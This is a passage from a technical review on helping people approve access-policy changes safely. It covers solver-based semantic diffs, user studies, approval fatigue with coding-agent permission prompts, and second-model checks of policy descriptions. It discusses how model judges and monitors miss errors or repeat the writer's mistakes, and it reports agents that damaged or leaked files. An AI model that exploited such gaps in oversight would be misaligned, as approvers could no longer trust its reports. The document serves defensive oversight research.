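| Which paths did the change add? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

All the gains were statistically significant except the one for naming a path. Participants also rated the work less demanding with the summary (3.27 on a seven-point scale) than without it (5.17). Their average confidence on the change task rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5, and this time their accuracy rose too.

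The two policies in the change task looked different but were equivalent, so the right answer to both questions was "none". Many participants who had only the raw text reported changes that did not exist.

The same design limits what the improvement shows, because the computed difference was empty and participants could read the answer directly from the summary. The task shows that people can recognise an empty difference, but a change like the hospital's, with 12 newly allowed requests across three roles, would be harder to judge. The audit task is better evidence because the policy did grant broad access, and all 41 participants described its scope correctly when they had the summary.

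The fixed order could also have inflated the gains, because everyone saw each policy a second time when they used the tool. Vatsa and colleagues chose this order because the summary would have given away the answers. To estimate the effect of a second look, they used the question about naming a path. Twelve people got it wrong from the raw text, and six more people were right with the summary. The team attributed this entire gain to practice, which means that a second look corrects half of all mistakes:

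```
removed paths:  16 + 0.5 × 25 = 28.5 correct   (observed: 38)
added paths:    18 + 0.5 × 23 = 29.5 correct   (observed: 39)
full scope:     25 + 0.5 × 16 = 33   correct   (observed: 41)
```

On this estimate, practice alone would have brought the score for removed paths to about 70%, well short of the observed 92.7%. A second look would have had to correct at least 88% of the mistakes on every question to explain all the gains. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the calculation relies on 12 people's mistakes and assumes that a second look helps equally with every question. A control group that saw the raw text twice would have given a firmer answer.

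### Rewording a rule or showing its effect

The capture-the-flag study gave people the same rule in other words, while the PolicySummarizer study gave them the rule's computed effect.

| | Siu and colleagues | Vatsa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 people, mostly without training in formal methods | 41 software engineers and graduate students |
| Question | Do these rules guarantee a win? | What does the policy allow, and what did the change alter? |
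| Help | the rule in English or as a tree | a pattern of the accessible resources |
| Work left to the reader | finding the consequences | reading the pattern |
| Effect on accuracy | no significant difference | significant gains on three of four questions |

The tasks differed in their participants, rules and scoring, so the gap between the results does not measure how much better a computed effect is than an English rendering. The results could still share an explanation, which is that people can usually read a rule's conditions but struggle to combine them. If so, a format that leaves the combining to the reader would help little, however clear its wording.

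Pick's experiment is closer to a direct test because every group worked on the same policies. The people who judged requests had less to combine, since software had already chosen the cases that mattered, and they scored 14 to 30 points higher than the readers.

None of these experiments tested accurate prose about a change's effect, which is the text that matters most for an approver. PolicySummarizer produced a pattern that software engineers could read but many managers could not. Nobody appears to have compared such a pattern with accurate prose, or tested whether people notice when a description disagrees with the computed effect.

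### Approval fatigue

Participants in an experiment read the material because that is their task, but an approver who sees the same kind of prompt many times a day may stop reading.

The best evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask the user for permission before they run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that had damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the permission prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some cases involved both problems.

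According to Zhong and colleagues, users accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. They conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Protective measures can have the same result. Some products run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. When a command fails there, the product shows a prompt offering to run it without the restriction, and after enough of these prompts people turn the sandbox off.

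The prompts are uninformative because they show the command, which may reveal little about its effect. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the file contains. Someone approving a policy change has a similar problem if the screen shows only "Update contractor access rules" or a few edited lines. Reading such a prompt more carefully would not help much, so a busy person has little reason to do it.

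The reports cannot show how common this behaviour is. People mostly report agents that go wrong, and the collection includes no matching set of sessions in which users read every prompt. An AI agent also assigned many of the labels, though the researchers had labelled 100 reports by hand and reviewed its work. The study did not vary the number of prompts, so the link between frequent prompts and blanket approval rests on users' accounts and earlier research into decision fatigue.

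Policy changes are probably much less frequent than an agent's commands, so approval fatigue should be less severe. But agents that propose changes continuously, such as Microsoft's agent for Conditional Access, could make them more frequent. A carelessly approved command does its damage when it runs, while a carelessly approved policy keeps allowing the wrong requests until someone changes it. Restoring the old policy stops further access, but it cannot recover records that someone has already exported.

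Fatigue also limits how many checks a designer can add. Prasad and colleagues report that people made a median of eight to 13 judgements per problem in the temporal logic test of Pick. That many is reasonable for a rule that opens patient records to a new group of staff, but an approver who had to make that many for every minor edit might soon accept whatever appeared.

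## How can software compute the exact effect of a rule change?

Software can turn the old and new policies into logical formulas and search for requests on which the two formulas disagree. The result, called a semantic difference, describes which requests change outcome, whereas a text comparison shows only which words changed.

### Why comparing the texts misleads

A large edit can change little or nothing. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing application has one rule, which lets people view and comment on photos they own and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners can view and comment on their photos, everyone can view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and nobody can view or comment on private files. The three rules read like the original, but the deny rule overrides the others, so owners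 can no longer open their own private photos. If the developer replaces the deny rule with an "unless private" clause on the image rule, the policy still looks quite different from the original but allows exactly the same requests.

Adding a single word to a policy can also open a system to everyone. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies for a message queue. The first has a condition that allows messages only from a named source. The second adds the prefix `ForAllValues` to that condition, which makes it also true when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

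Exceptions cause similar trouble. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a company that lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. An author might naturally write the network exception as a separate allow rule. This is valid Cedar, but it also lets managers on the network make payments outside business hours.

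Current models often make such mistakes when they write rules. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 one attempt at writing a policy for each of 375 scenarios. Over 97% of the policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of what they allowed. Describing a rule is a different task from writing one, but these results are a reason to compute the effect of a change instead of asking a model to work it out.

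### From two policies to two questions

The method has four steps.

1. Write the old policy as a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows. At least one allow rule must apply and no deny rule may apply.
2. Write the new policy as a formula in the same way.
3. Ask a solver for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses.
4. Ask for a request that the old policy allows and the new one refuses.

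If the solver proves that neither request exists, the policies are equivalent. Otherwise, each request it finds is a concrete example to show the approver.

At the hospital, a request consists of a role, an action and a ward. The two policies become:

```
old = (role is nurse or role is doctor) and action is read
new = not (role is contractor and ward is not A)
```

The new policy's allow rule covers every request, so only its deny rule remains in the formula. The two questions are:

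```
newly allowed:  new and not old
newly refused:  old and not new
```

The solver finds no request that the old policy allows and the new one refuses, because the old policy allows only nurses and doctors, the new one refuses only contractors, and each request has one role. This proves that nobody loses access, provided that nobody holds two roles.

The solver might return "nurse, export, ward C" when queried for a newly allowed request. To find the others, the software repeats the query, each time excluding the requests already found. The first 12 queries each return a request, and the 13th returns none. Which request comes first is arbitrary, so an approver who sees only one example could see "contractor, read, ward A" and never learn that nurses can now export from ward C.

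A program could also test all 30 of the hospital's requests directly. But a policy on file names can cover an unlimited number of requests, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) recommends a solver wherever software cannot list every request. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that tests compare two policies only on the requests someone chose, while a solver covers every request that the system's declared types of people, actions and resources permit.

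### Tools since 2005

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, an early tool for this kind of comparison. Margrave reads policies written in XACML, a standard policy language, and represents each one as a decision diagram instead of using a solver. A decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person a student?", that ends in a decision. To compare two policies, Margrave follows both diagrams together and records each pair of decisions, such as "no rule applied before, allowed now".

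In the team's main example, a university lets teaching assistants handle grades but carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight combinations of role, action and grade type that the new policy allows. Four involve external grades, which only faculty should assign. An administrator could spot the mistake from this list even if nobody had specified that external grades were off limits. This is useful because few organisations write down precisely what their policies must guarantee.

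Margrave printed its results as rows of ones and zeros, which Fisler and colleagues considered too raw for end users. A later version, documented in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, has a COMPARE command and can print a scenario. In one example, a reviewer who is also an author asks to read a paper they were assigned despite a conflict of interest.

Zelkova, a tool by Backes and colleagues, uses solvers to analyse AWS policies. One of their examples compares two policies for a course folder. The narrow policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The broad policy lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the broad policy allows every request the narrow one does. The broad policy also lets the public read the class roster, which a reader could not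 tell from the label "more permissive".

As of 2018, Zelkova compared two policies and returned "less permissive", "more permissive", "equivalent" or "incomparable". "Incomparable" means that each policy allows something the other refuses. Zelkova returned "unknown" if it ran out of time or met a construct it could not handle. It did not yet return a concrete request, but that was planned. In a test of a million randomly chosen questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

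AWS also offers its customers a check for new access. AWS's sample output shows "FAIL" and the number of a rule that grants new access. If several rules do, the check reports only one at a time, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. The check doesn't detect lost access, so a change that only locked out the entire staff would pass.

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a different AWS tool, which reduces a single complex policy to a short set of positive statements about who has access. This is closer to what an approver needs, but an approver also has to know who had access before the change.

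Other researchers measure how much a policy allows. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, use a model counter, which counts the solutions to a formula instead of returning one. Their tool, presented in *Quacky*, calculates which of two policies is more permissive and by how much. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes separate counts for the requests that only the first policy allows and those that only the second allows. Separate counts are necessary because a policy can change while its total stays the same. If the hospital moved its contractors from ward A to ward B, the policy would still allow 22 requests, but two of them would be new, and two requests it used to allow would be refused.

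Cedar's designers restricted the language so that a solver could analyse it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a to-do application. One rule lets everyone create lists and see which lists they own, and another stops interns from creating lists. A developer merges them into one rule that covers everyone except interns. The solver reveals the mistake by finding a request that the old policy allows and the new one refuses, in which an intern named Aaron asks to see the lists he owns.

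AWS's open-source command-line tool for Cedar prints a table that gives each combination of user type, action and resource type one of Zelkova's four labels. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes software that returns an example request with the facts it depends on, such as which groups a person belongs to. On eight published sets of policies, the software took a median of less than 40 milliseconds to solve a query. Torlak also proved that five of the software's analyses are correct, provided the solver is correct. A version of these analyses runs in production at AWS.

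For the hospital's change, the tools would produce quite different output.

| Tool | Likely output for the hospital's change |
|---|---|
| Margrave | rows covering the 12 newly allowed requests |
| Zelkova, as of 2018 | "more permissive" |
| AWS's check for new access | "FAIL" and the number of the allow rule |
| Directional counts | 12 newly allowed, 0 newly refused |
| Cedar command-line tool | "More Permissive" for reading and for exporting |
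| SymCert | one example request, with supporting facts |

Only Margrave's output covers the entire effect, and its list would be very long for a large policy. The other results are correct, but none shows the approver that contractors gain access to ward A and the clinical staff gain export rights everywhere.

### How PolicySummarizer makes the difference readable

PolicySummarizer, the tool that Vatsa and colleagues tested in the user study described earlier, tries to present the whole effect in a short form. It runs these steps once for newly allowed requests and once for newly refused ones:

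1. It writes the difference between the policies as a formula, as above.
2. It turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. The automaton accepts exactly the requests in the difference. If it accepts none, the tool reports an empty difference and stops.
3. It discards everything except the name of the resource and converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that matches a set of names. This extracted pattern is exact but usually far too long to read.
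4. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites the pattern in a shorter form. If the result isn't a valid pattern, the tool returns the error message to the model and asks again, up to five times.
5. The tool compares the short pattern with the exact one by counting the names that each matches.
6. If the overlap reaches a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the short pattern. Otherwise, it shows the exact one.

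The overlap, also known as the Jaccard similarity, is a fraction between 0 and 1:

```
overlap = names that both patterns match / names that at least one pattern matches
```

In the example of the musician who shares songs and lyrics, the exact pattern for the new policy is over 4,000 characters long. The model shortened it to the pattern shown earlier, `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, with a reported overlap of 1.0.

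Even this short pattern is easy to misread. The policy covers song files whose names end in ".mp3", but in standard notation the printed pattern would also match "songmp3", which has no dot. Since the paper reports a perfect overlap, the most likely explanations are a character lost in printing or a tool that handles dots differently. Few approvers would notice the discrepancy.

A long list of examples is a poor basis for a description, even when every example is correct, and the model does much better with the exact pattern. When Vatsa and colleagues had it generalise from 1,000 solver answers for each of 41 policies, the average overlap was 0.322, compared with 0.889 for 1,000 names drawn at random from the exact pattern. Across a larger set of 546 AWS policies, the average was 0.718 with random names and 0.910 with the exact pattern itself.

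To test the tool on changes, the team paired 546 altered policies with their originals. The altered policy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126. The solver ran out of time on the other 26.

| | Newly refused requests | Newly allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Differences to describe | 92 | 346 |
| Valid short patterns | 91 | 340 |
| Mean overlap | 0.967 | 0.894 |
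| Exact match | 96.7% | 87.6% |
| No overlap, or almost none | 3.3% | 7.4% |

Almost no pattern was about 89% right, even though the mean was 0.894. For newly allowed requests, 298 patterns were exact, 25 had practically no overlap, and the remaining 17 must have averaged about 0.35 to produce that mean. For newly refused requests, every valid pattern was either exact or almost entirely wrong. These results are the best of five attempts for each difference, so a single attempt would probably do worse.

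The model did worse on newly allowed requests, where an error could hide access that nobody meant to grant. The threshold guards against such errors, and Vatsa and colleagues recommend setting it to 1.0 for reviews that need high assurance. They describe anything lower as guidance only. At 1.0, the tool would reject the short pattern in 48 of the 346 newly allowed cases, or about one in seven, and show the approver the exact one, which could run to thousands of characters.

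### What the overlap score hides

The same score could measure a prose description by comparing the changes it describes with the real ones. Suppose a description of the hospital's change covers 11 of the 12 real changes, leaving out only that contractors can export records from ward A, and includes no false ones. Its overlap is 11/12, or 0.92, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. But the missing change may be the most serious one, because people from outside the hospital could take away copies of patient records.

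| Error in the description | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Omits contractors' exports from ward A | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Omits nurses' exports from ward E | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Adds that contractors can read ward B | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| Omits all exports by nurses | 7/12 = 0.58 |

The score counts every request equally, so it cannot distinguish a serious omission from a minor one, or an omission from an invented change. The problem is worse for larger policies. If the hospital had 50 wards, the change would newly allow 102 requests, and a description that left out the contractors' exports would score 0.99.

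File names distort the count further, because a pattern can match far more long names than short ones. PolicySummarizer counts AWS resource names of up to 100 characters, drawn from 95 printable characters. A song's name has 12 fixed characters, in "mp3s/A1/" and ".mp3", which leaves up to 88 free. A lyrics file has 14 fixed characters and up to 86 free. The two extra free characters allow about 95 × 95 = 9,025 times as many song names as lyrics names. A pattern that left out the lyrics folder would therefore have an overlap of about 0.9999, and one that left out the songs would have an overlap of about 0.0001, even if the two folders contained the same number of real files.

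This may help explain why so few of the measured scores fall in the middle. It also means that a score near zero doesn't always indicate a useless pattern, and that a threshold of 0.999 could let through the omission of a whole folder.

A designer could give sensitive requests more weight, but someone would have to decide in advance which requests are sensitive. It is safer to require an exact match and, when there isn't one, to list the changes that the description gets wrong. Software that can compute the overlap can also compute this list. In the hospital example, the list has one entry, "contractor, export, ward A", which is much more informative to an approver than 0.92.

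### Limits of the computation

PolicySummarizer can count names only up to a maximum length, because a pattern may match infinitely many. The limit is 100 characters for AWS and 250 for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. An overlap of 1.0 therefore shows only that the two patterns match the same names within the limit. Vatsa and colleagues chose limits that covered the names in their data, but an organisation with longer names would need higher limits.

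The tool's summaries also cover only resources, not who gets access or what they can do. The hospital's change lets clinical staff export records from all five wards, so the summary of newly allowed access would be "wards A to E". The summary would be the same if the change gave contractors no new access. Vatsa and colleagues say the automaton contains the full requests, so the method could be extended to people, actions and conditions.

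Some of the relevant facts are outside the policy. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* states that its custom checks use only what the policies contain and cannot determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. Similarly, a solver can prove that contractors will get access to ward A, but it needs the staff directory to identify them.

Assumptions about these facts can change the answer. Fisler and colleagues encountered this at their university, where Margrave found a violation that required someone to be both a student and a faculty member. They added a constraint to rule out that combination. The hospital example also assumes that each request has only one role. If a doctor is also a contractor, the old policy lets them read records in all five wards, but the new deny rule blocks wards B to E, so "Nobody loses any access" is false. A solver would find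 this case if it allowed people to have two roles, but would prove the case impossible if it assumed they had only one.

Some rule languages are too expressive for a solver to handle reliably. Cutler and colleagues faced this in Cedar, where groups can belong to other groups but no group may contain itself. Stating that condition for every possible group makes the problem undecidable, meaning no program can always answer it, and in practice solvers time out or return "unknown". The team instead stated the condition only for the groups and other items that a given policy can refer to. Cedar also has no general loops, which would make analysis much harder.

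AWS's older policy language is decidable but can be slow to analyse because of its wildcards, which stand for any text. Backes and colleagues found that two leading solvers could not determine whether any name matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, so they built an extension for such cases. Margrave avoided some of these problems by supporting only part of XACML and leaving out complex conditions.

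When a solver times out, as it did on 4.8% of Vatsa and colleagues' pairs, the effect of the change remains unknown. An approver who sees no differences listed might assume there are none, so the software has to show whether the solver proved that or timed out.

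## Can a second model catch a wrong description?

A solver can compute the exact effect of a rule change but cannot read prose, so it cannot check a description on its own. A second language model can make this check possible through back-translation. It turns the description into a formal rule without seeing the original rule, or turns the rule into prose without seeing the original description. Another model or a program then compares the result with the original.

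### Two ways to compare a description with a rule

In a text comparison, a model that has not seen the description reads the old and new policies and writes its own account of the change. Another model, the judge, reads the description and this account and decides whether they mean the same thing.

In a rule comparison, a model reads the old policy and the description, then works backward to write the new policy that the description implies. A solver then searches for a request that gets different results under the rebuilt policy and the real new policy. Vatsa and colleagues used this method on explanations of single policies in their experiment with 587 policies.

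Either method could catch the hospital description "Contractors can now read ward A records", which is true but leaves out 11 of the 12 changes. In a rule comparison, the model would add one permission to the old policy, so the rebuilt policy would allow 11 requests where the real one allows 22. The solver might return "nurse, export, ward C" as a request that only the real policy allows. In a text comparison, the blind account should include the fact that nurses and doctors can now export records, and the judge should find that the description leaves this out.

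| | Text comparison | Rule comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model writes | prose from the rule | a rule from the prose |
| What compares the two | another model | a solver |
| Typical false alarm | the judge objects to harmless wording | the model writes a wrong rule from a correct description |
| Typical missed error | the second model repeats the writer's mistake, or the judge overlooks a difference | the model guesses correctly what a vague description meant |

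A solver spots differences more reliably than a model judge does. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which a model judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that an automatic test caught. But a rule comparison needs a model to write a rule from prose, which seems harder than describing a rule in prose. *claimcheck* also cites an early finding that OpenAI's Codex translated a formal proof language into English far more reliably than the reverse. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got only about a third of their Cedar policies fully right, so a rule comparison could flag many correct descriptions as wrong.

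### Why the second model must not see the description

A reader who already knows what a rule is supposed to do is likely to read that meaning into it. Amster and colleagues give the example of a program that should sort a list. Its formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model that has read "sort a list" will tend to assume that the specification covers sorting, and may not notice that it doesn't require the output to contain the original items. Withholding that text from the model always prevents this, but telling the model to ignore it may not.

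When the team showed the second model the English text, the system caught between 6.0 and 8.8 percentage points fewer mismatches and passed at least as many of the pairs that really matched. The model became more likely to accept a pair, whether or not it matched.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a blind reader for the same reason. The paper's software blocks AI agents' actions that break a policy, and a model translates the policy from English into Datalog, a logic language. The blind reader gets only one formal rule and its clause number, describes the rule in English, and then compares this description with the original clause. The main worry is an ambiguous rule, because a reader who has already seen the clause will probably interpret the rule to match it.

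Hints can also reach the model by accident. Amster and colleagues discarded earlier results because the prompts had included each test item's name, which showed how the team had built the item. In an access policy, a rule named "contractors-ward-A-only" or a comment about the rule's purpose could also steer the second model. A careful designer would remove names, comments and the proposer's reasons before the blind reading.

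### How well the text comparison works

Amster and colleagues' tool, also called claimcheck, uses two model calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 translates the formal text into English without seeing the original English requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the translation with that requirement. In one test case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal text removed the last one. Only the slice's start and end positions were wrong. Haiku translated the formal text as keeping everything except the last element, and Sonnet reported the mismatch.

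The team tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal text. Of these, 362 come from textbook programs and use Dafny, a programming language that lets a machine check a program against its specification. The rest state competition mathematics problems in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, languages for computer-checked proofs. In 1,380 pairs, the two sides disagree because one was deliberately altered.

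A judge could do well on such a test by detecting edits instead of comparing meanings. To prevent this, the team rewrote the formal text in 1,029 of the 1,854 matching pairs without changing its meaning, for example by joining two conditions with "and". A judge that rejects every edited text will get these pairs wrong.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of mismatched pairs the system flags and the share of matching pairs it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

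| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both sides | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same call with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Blind reader, judge sees the formal text too | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Blind reader, judge sees only prose | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

claimcheck did best in all four languages. Part of its lead over the plain call came from the list, which its judge also receives. Against the call with the same list, it gained 4.2 to 6.0 points.

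Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. In Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of mismatches, compared with 92.3% for the single call. In Lean, it caught 88.4%, compared with 95.9%, so it missed nearly three times as many. An organisation that worries more about missed errors than false alarms might not prefer claimcheck.

The gain also depends on the judge, and a blind reader may add little to one that already reads formal text well. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the blind method raised the Lean score from 54.7% to 82.2%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4% to 94.8% in a single call. Once it had the list, adding a blind reader moved its score up or down by less than a point. These tests used the version whose judge also sees the formal text, so the better version might still have helped a little.

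An earlier experiment was less favourable to back-translation. In Mathesis, a 2025 study that Amster and colleagues cite, it scored 0.65 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, while a model that saw both sides scored 0.85. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, and tested it on statements that models had written, whereas the mismatches in the claimcheck test were planted.

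### Would it work on descriptions of policy changes?

claimcheck tests whether a formal text matches a requirement, so its use on descriptions of rule changes is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because a comparison of two texts should reveal a difference whichever side is wrong. In 62 of the Dafny pairs, the formal text was correct and the English was the altered side, as with a valid rule that has a wrong description. A single call that saw both sides missed a quarter of these.

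Policy changes are also harder to check than the test items were. Each item was a single short contract or theorem, and Amster and colleagues say they did not test longer material. Many of the planted errors were also easy to spot. In Isabelle, 92% of the mismatched formal texts stated the opposite of what they should have, as did 83% in Rocq.

A blind reader of a policy change has to read two complete policies and work out how their rules combine, which the models in Vatsa and colleagues' experiment did poorly. Software could make this easier by computing the effect of the change and giving the reader that instead of the two policies. The reader would then only have to describe 12 newly allowed requests.

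### Why most warnings may be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if few of the descriptions are wrong. In Dafny, claimcheck caught 94.5% of mismatches and passed 91.7% of matching pairs. Suppose it did equally well on 1,000 descriptions, of which 50 are wrong:

```
wrong descriptions caught:   50 × 0.945  ≈ 47
wrong descriptions missed:   50 × 0.055  ≈  3
good descriptions flagged:  950 × 0.083  ≈ 79
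```

The check would raise 126 warnings, and 47 of them (about 37%) would be correct. That share depends heavily on how many descriptions are wrong to begin with.

| Wrong descriptions in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good ones flagged | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 189 | 11 | 66 | 74% |
| 50 | 47 | 3 | 79 | 37% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 82 | 10% |

At the Lean rates, the check would catch 44 of the 50 wrong descriptions, miss six and flag about 120 good ones. Even the Dafny rates are uncertain, because they come from only about ten missed errors and 15 false alarms.

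The check would still be useful. Before it runs, one description in 20 is wrong, while only about three of the 874 that pass are wrong. But nearly two in three of the warnings on the other 126 are false, so if the approval screen showed them all, approvers would soon learn to ignore them. It would be better to send flagged descriptions to someone who can read the policy language.

Software could instead discard each flagged description and ask for a new one. This takes little effort, but it gives a wrong description more chances to get through. If a model misdescribes a change every time, and the check has a 94.5% chance of catching each draft, the chance that at least one of ten drafts passes is 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. A limit of one or two rewrites, followed by human review, would avoid most of this risk.

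### Better writers and outdated judges

The same arithmetic means that a check's warnings become less trustworthy as the writing model improves. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, express it as a formula. Let *e* be the share of texts that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong texts that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of good texts that it rejects:

```
share of rejections that are real = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
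```

If the second model misses 10% of wrong descriptions (*m*) and rejects 10% of correct ones (*f*), 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of descriptions are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong. At claimcheck's error rates for Dafny, most rejections are false alarms when fewer than about 8% of descriptions are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues observed this shift in translations of 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 67 translations that an agent built on GPT-5.2 had written in valid Lean. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of them, or 81%. The team then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their translations, but a review found errors in only four, or 7%.

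The review attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the original statements and seven to one or the other. GPT-5.2 had rejected correct translations that used an unusual form. In one case it graded the two models' almost identical translations 10 and 2 out of 10. It also gave different grades to the translations in nine pairs that Lean proved had the same meaning.

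These labels come from two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Opus was reviewing its own translations. Together, the two reviewers found 47 of 57 errors that people had identified. Even if they also missed about one in six errors here, only about five of the 54 rejections would have caught real errors. The nine proofs do not depend on either reviewer's judgement.

An organisation that upgrades the model writing its policy descriptions should therefore upgrade the judge as well. If a smaller share of the judge's warnings turn out to be correct, the writing model may have improved, the judge may be unable to follow its new style, or both. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the warnings and a sample of the descriptions that passed by hand.

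### A round trip through Texas law

The best evidence on comparing rules with a solver comes from legal texts. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. Each rule went through four steps:

1. A model translated the rule from English into a logical formula.
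2. The model translated the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translated this new English text into a second formula.
4. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent.

Before repairs, the formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) and the set of statutes. When they disagreed, a model tried to find and redo the faulty step, up to three times. This raised agreement to between 78.9% and 85.7%.

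Disagreement was often a false alarm. One of the researchers compared 25 original rules with their first formulas, without seeing the solver's verdicts. Where the formulas had agreed, 13 of the 14 first formulas were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Where they had disagreed, eight of the 11 were still faithful and three had a detail wrong. Often the first translation was correct and a later step changed the meaning. These figures are rough because they come from one reader and 25 rules, but they suggest that a failed round trip is a reason to check a rule, not evidence that it is wrong.

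Exceptions were among the hardest cases. For each of twenty-six rules, every repair method failed on at least one combination of model and statutes. In some, the law suspended a duty under one condition, the model restated the exception as a positive rule, and the next translation reversed the meaning. Others contained nested conditions or a numeric limit that depended on something else. Many access policies have the same features, such as "unless ward = A" or a refund limit that depends on the customer's tier.

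Amrollahi and colleagues warn that two formulas can agree and both be wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English text made from it and the second formula will lack that condition too, so the solver will find the two formulas equivalent. The repair process adds to this risk because its only goal is agreement. A separate language model that compared the English texts still found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed.

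Round-trip checking suits policy changes because the real rule is already formal. A model can turn the description of that rule back into a formal rule, and the solver can compare the result with what the machine will enforce. If the description omits a condition, the rebuilt rule should omit it too, and the solver will find the difference. The check can still miss a vague description if the rebuilding model correctly guesses what it means but the approver would not.

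### Reading back single facts

A simpler check, which Handschuh and colleagues call a read-back check, covers a few facts instead of a whole rule. A second model sees only the finished text and extracts certain facts, such as a decision, an amount or a date. Ordinary software then compares them with the facts the text was supposed to state.

In the hospital example, the second model could read the description and fill in a table of who gains or loses access, to which action and in which wards. Software could expand that table into individual requests and compare them with the computed effect of the policy change. If the description said "Contractors can now read and export records" and the second model entered "all wards", the software would find eight changes in wards B to E that the policy does not make, and ten changes to exports by nurses and doctors that the table leaves out. The second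 model would not have to write a valid policy, and no model would judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

The only figure for this check comes from a hackathon in October 2026. According to Handschuh and colleagues, one entry used a second model with 70 billion parameters to check 2,078 instructions. The share whose meaning had changed fell from 4.6% to 0.2%, or from about 96 instructions to about four. Handschuh and colleagues took the numbers from a results file and did not rerun the test. The figure doesn't show how many correct instructions the model rejected, and a very strict model could achieve the same reduction by rejecting many of them.

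### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A check by the same model that wrote the description is weaker than a check by an independent reader. Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 got the same seven cases wrong in all ten repetitions. A model that misreads an exception every time will omit it from both the description and the blind account, so the judge will find that the two texts agree.

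Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 descriptions are wrong, but that 20 of the errors come from exceptions that the model always misreads. If the blind reader is the same model, it will repeat those 20 mistakes. At claimcheck's Dafny rate, it will catch about 28 of the other 30, so the check will miss 22 wrong descriptions instead of three. The 20/30 split is invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real one for policy descriptions.

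The claimcheck test could not reveal this problem because its errors were deliberate edits, not a model's misreadings. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost the same whether it did both the blind reading and the judging or only judged Haiku's readings. That is reassuring about using one model for both parts of the check, but it doesn't show that the model can find its own mistakes.

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system. Besides the blind reading, a model acting as judge reads the English policy and labels each decision in a recorded conversation as right or wrong. Their software revises the formal policy until the policy matches these labels or someone rules that a label is wrong. The same model also does the translation, so if it misreads a clause the same way in both roles, there is no disagreement to detect.

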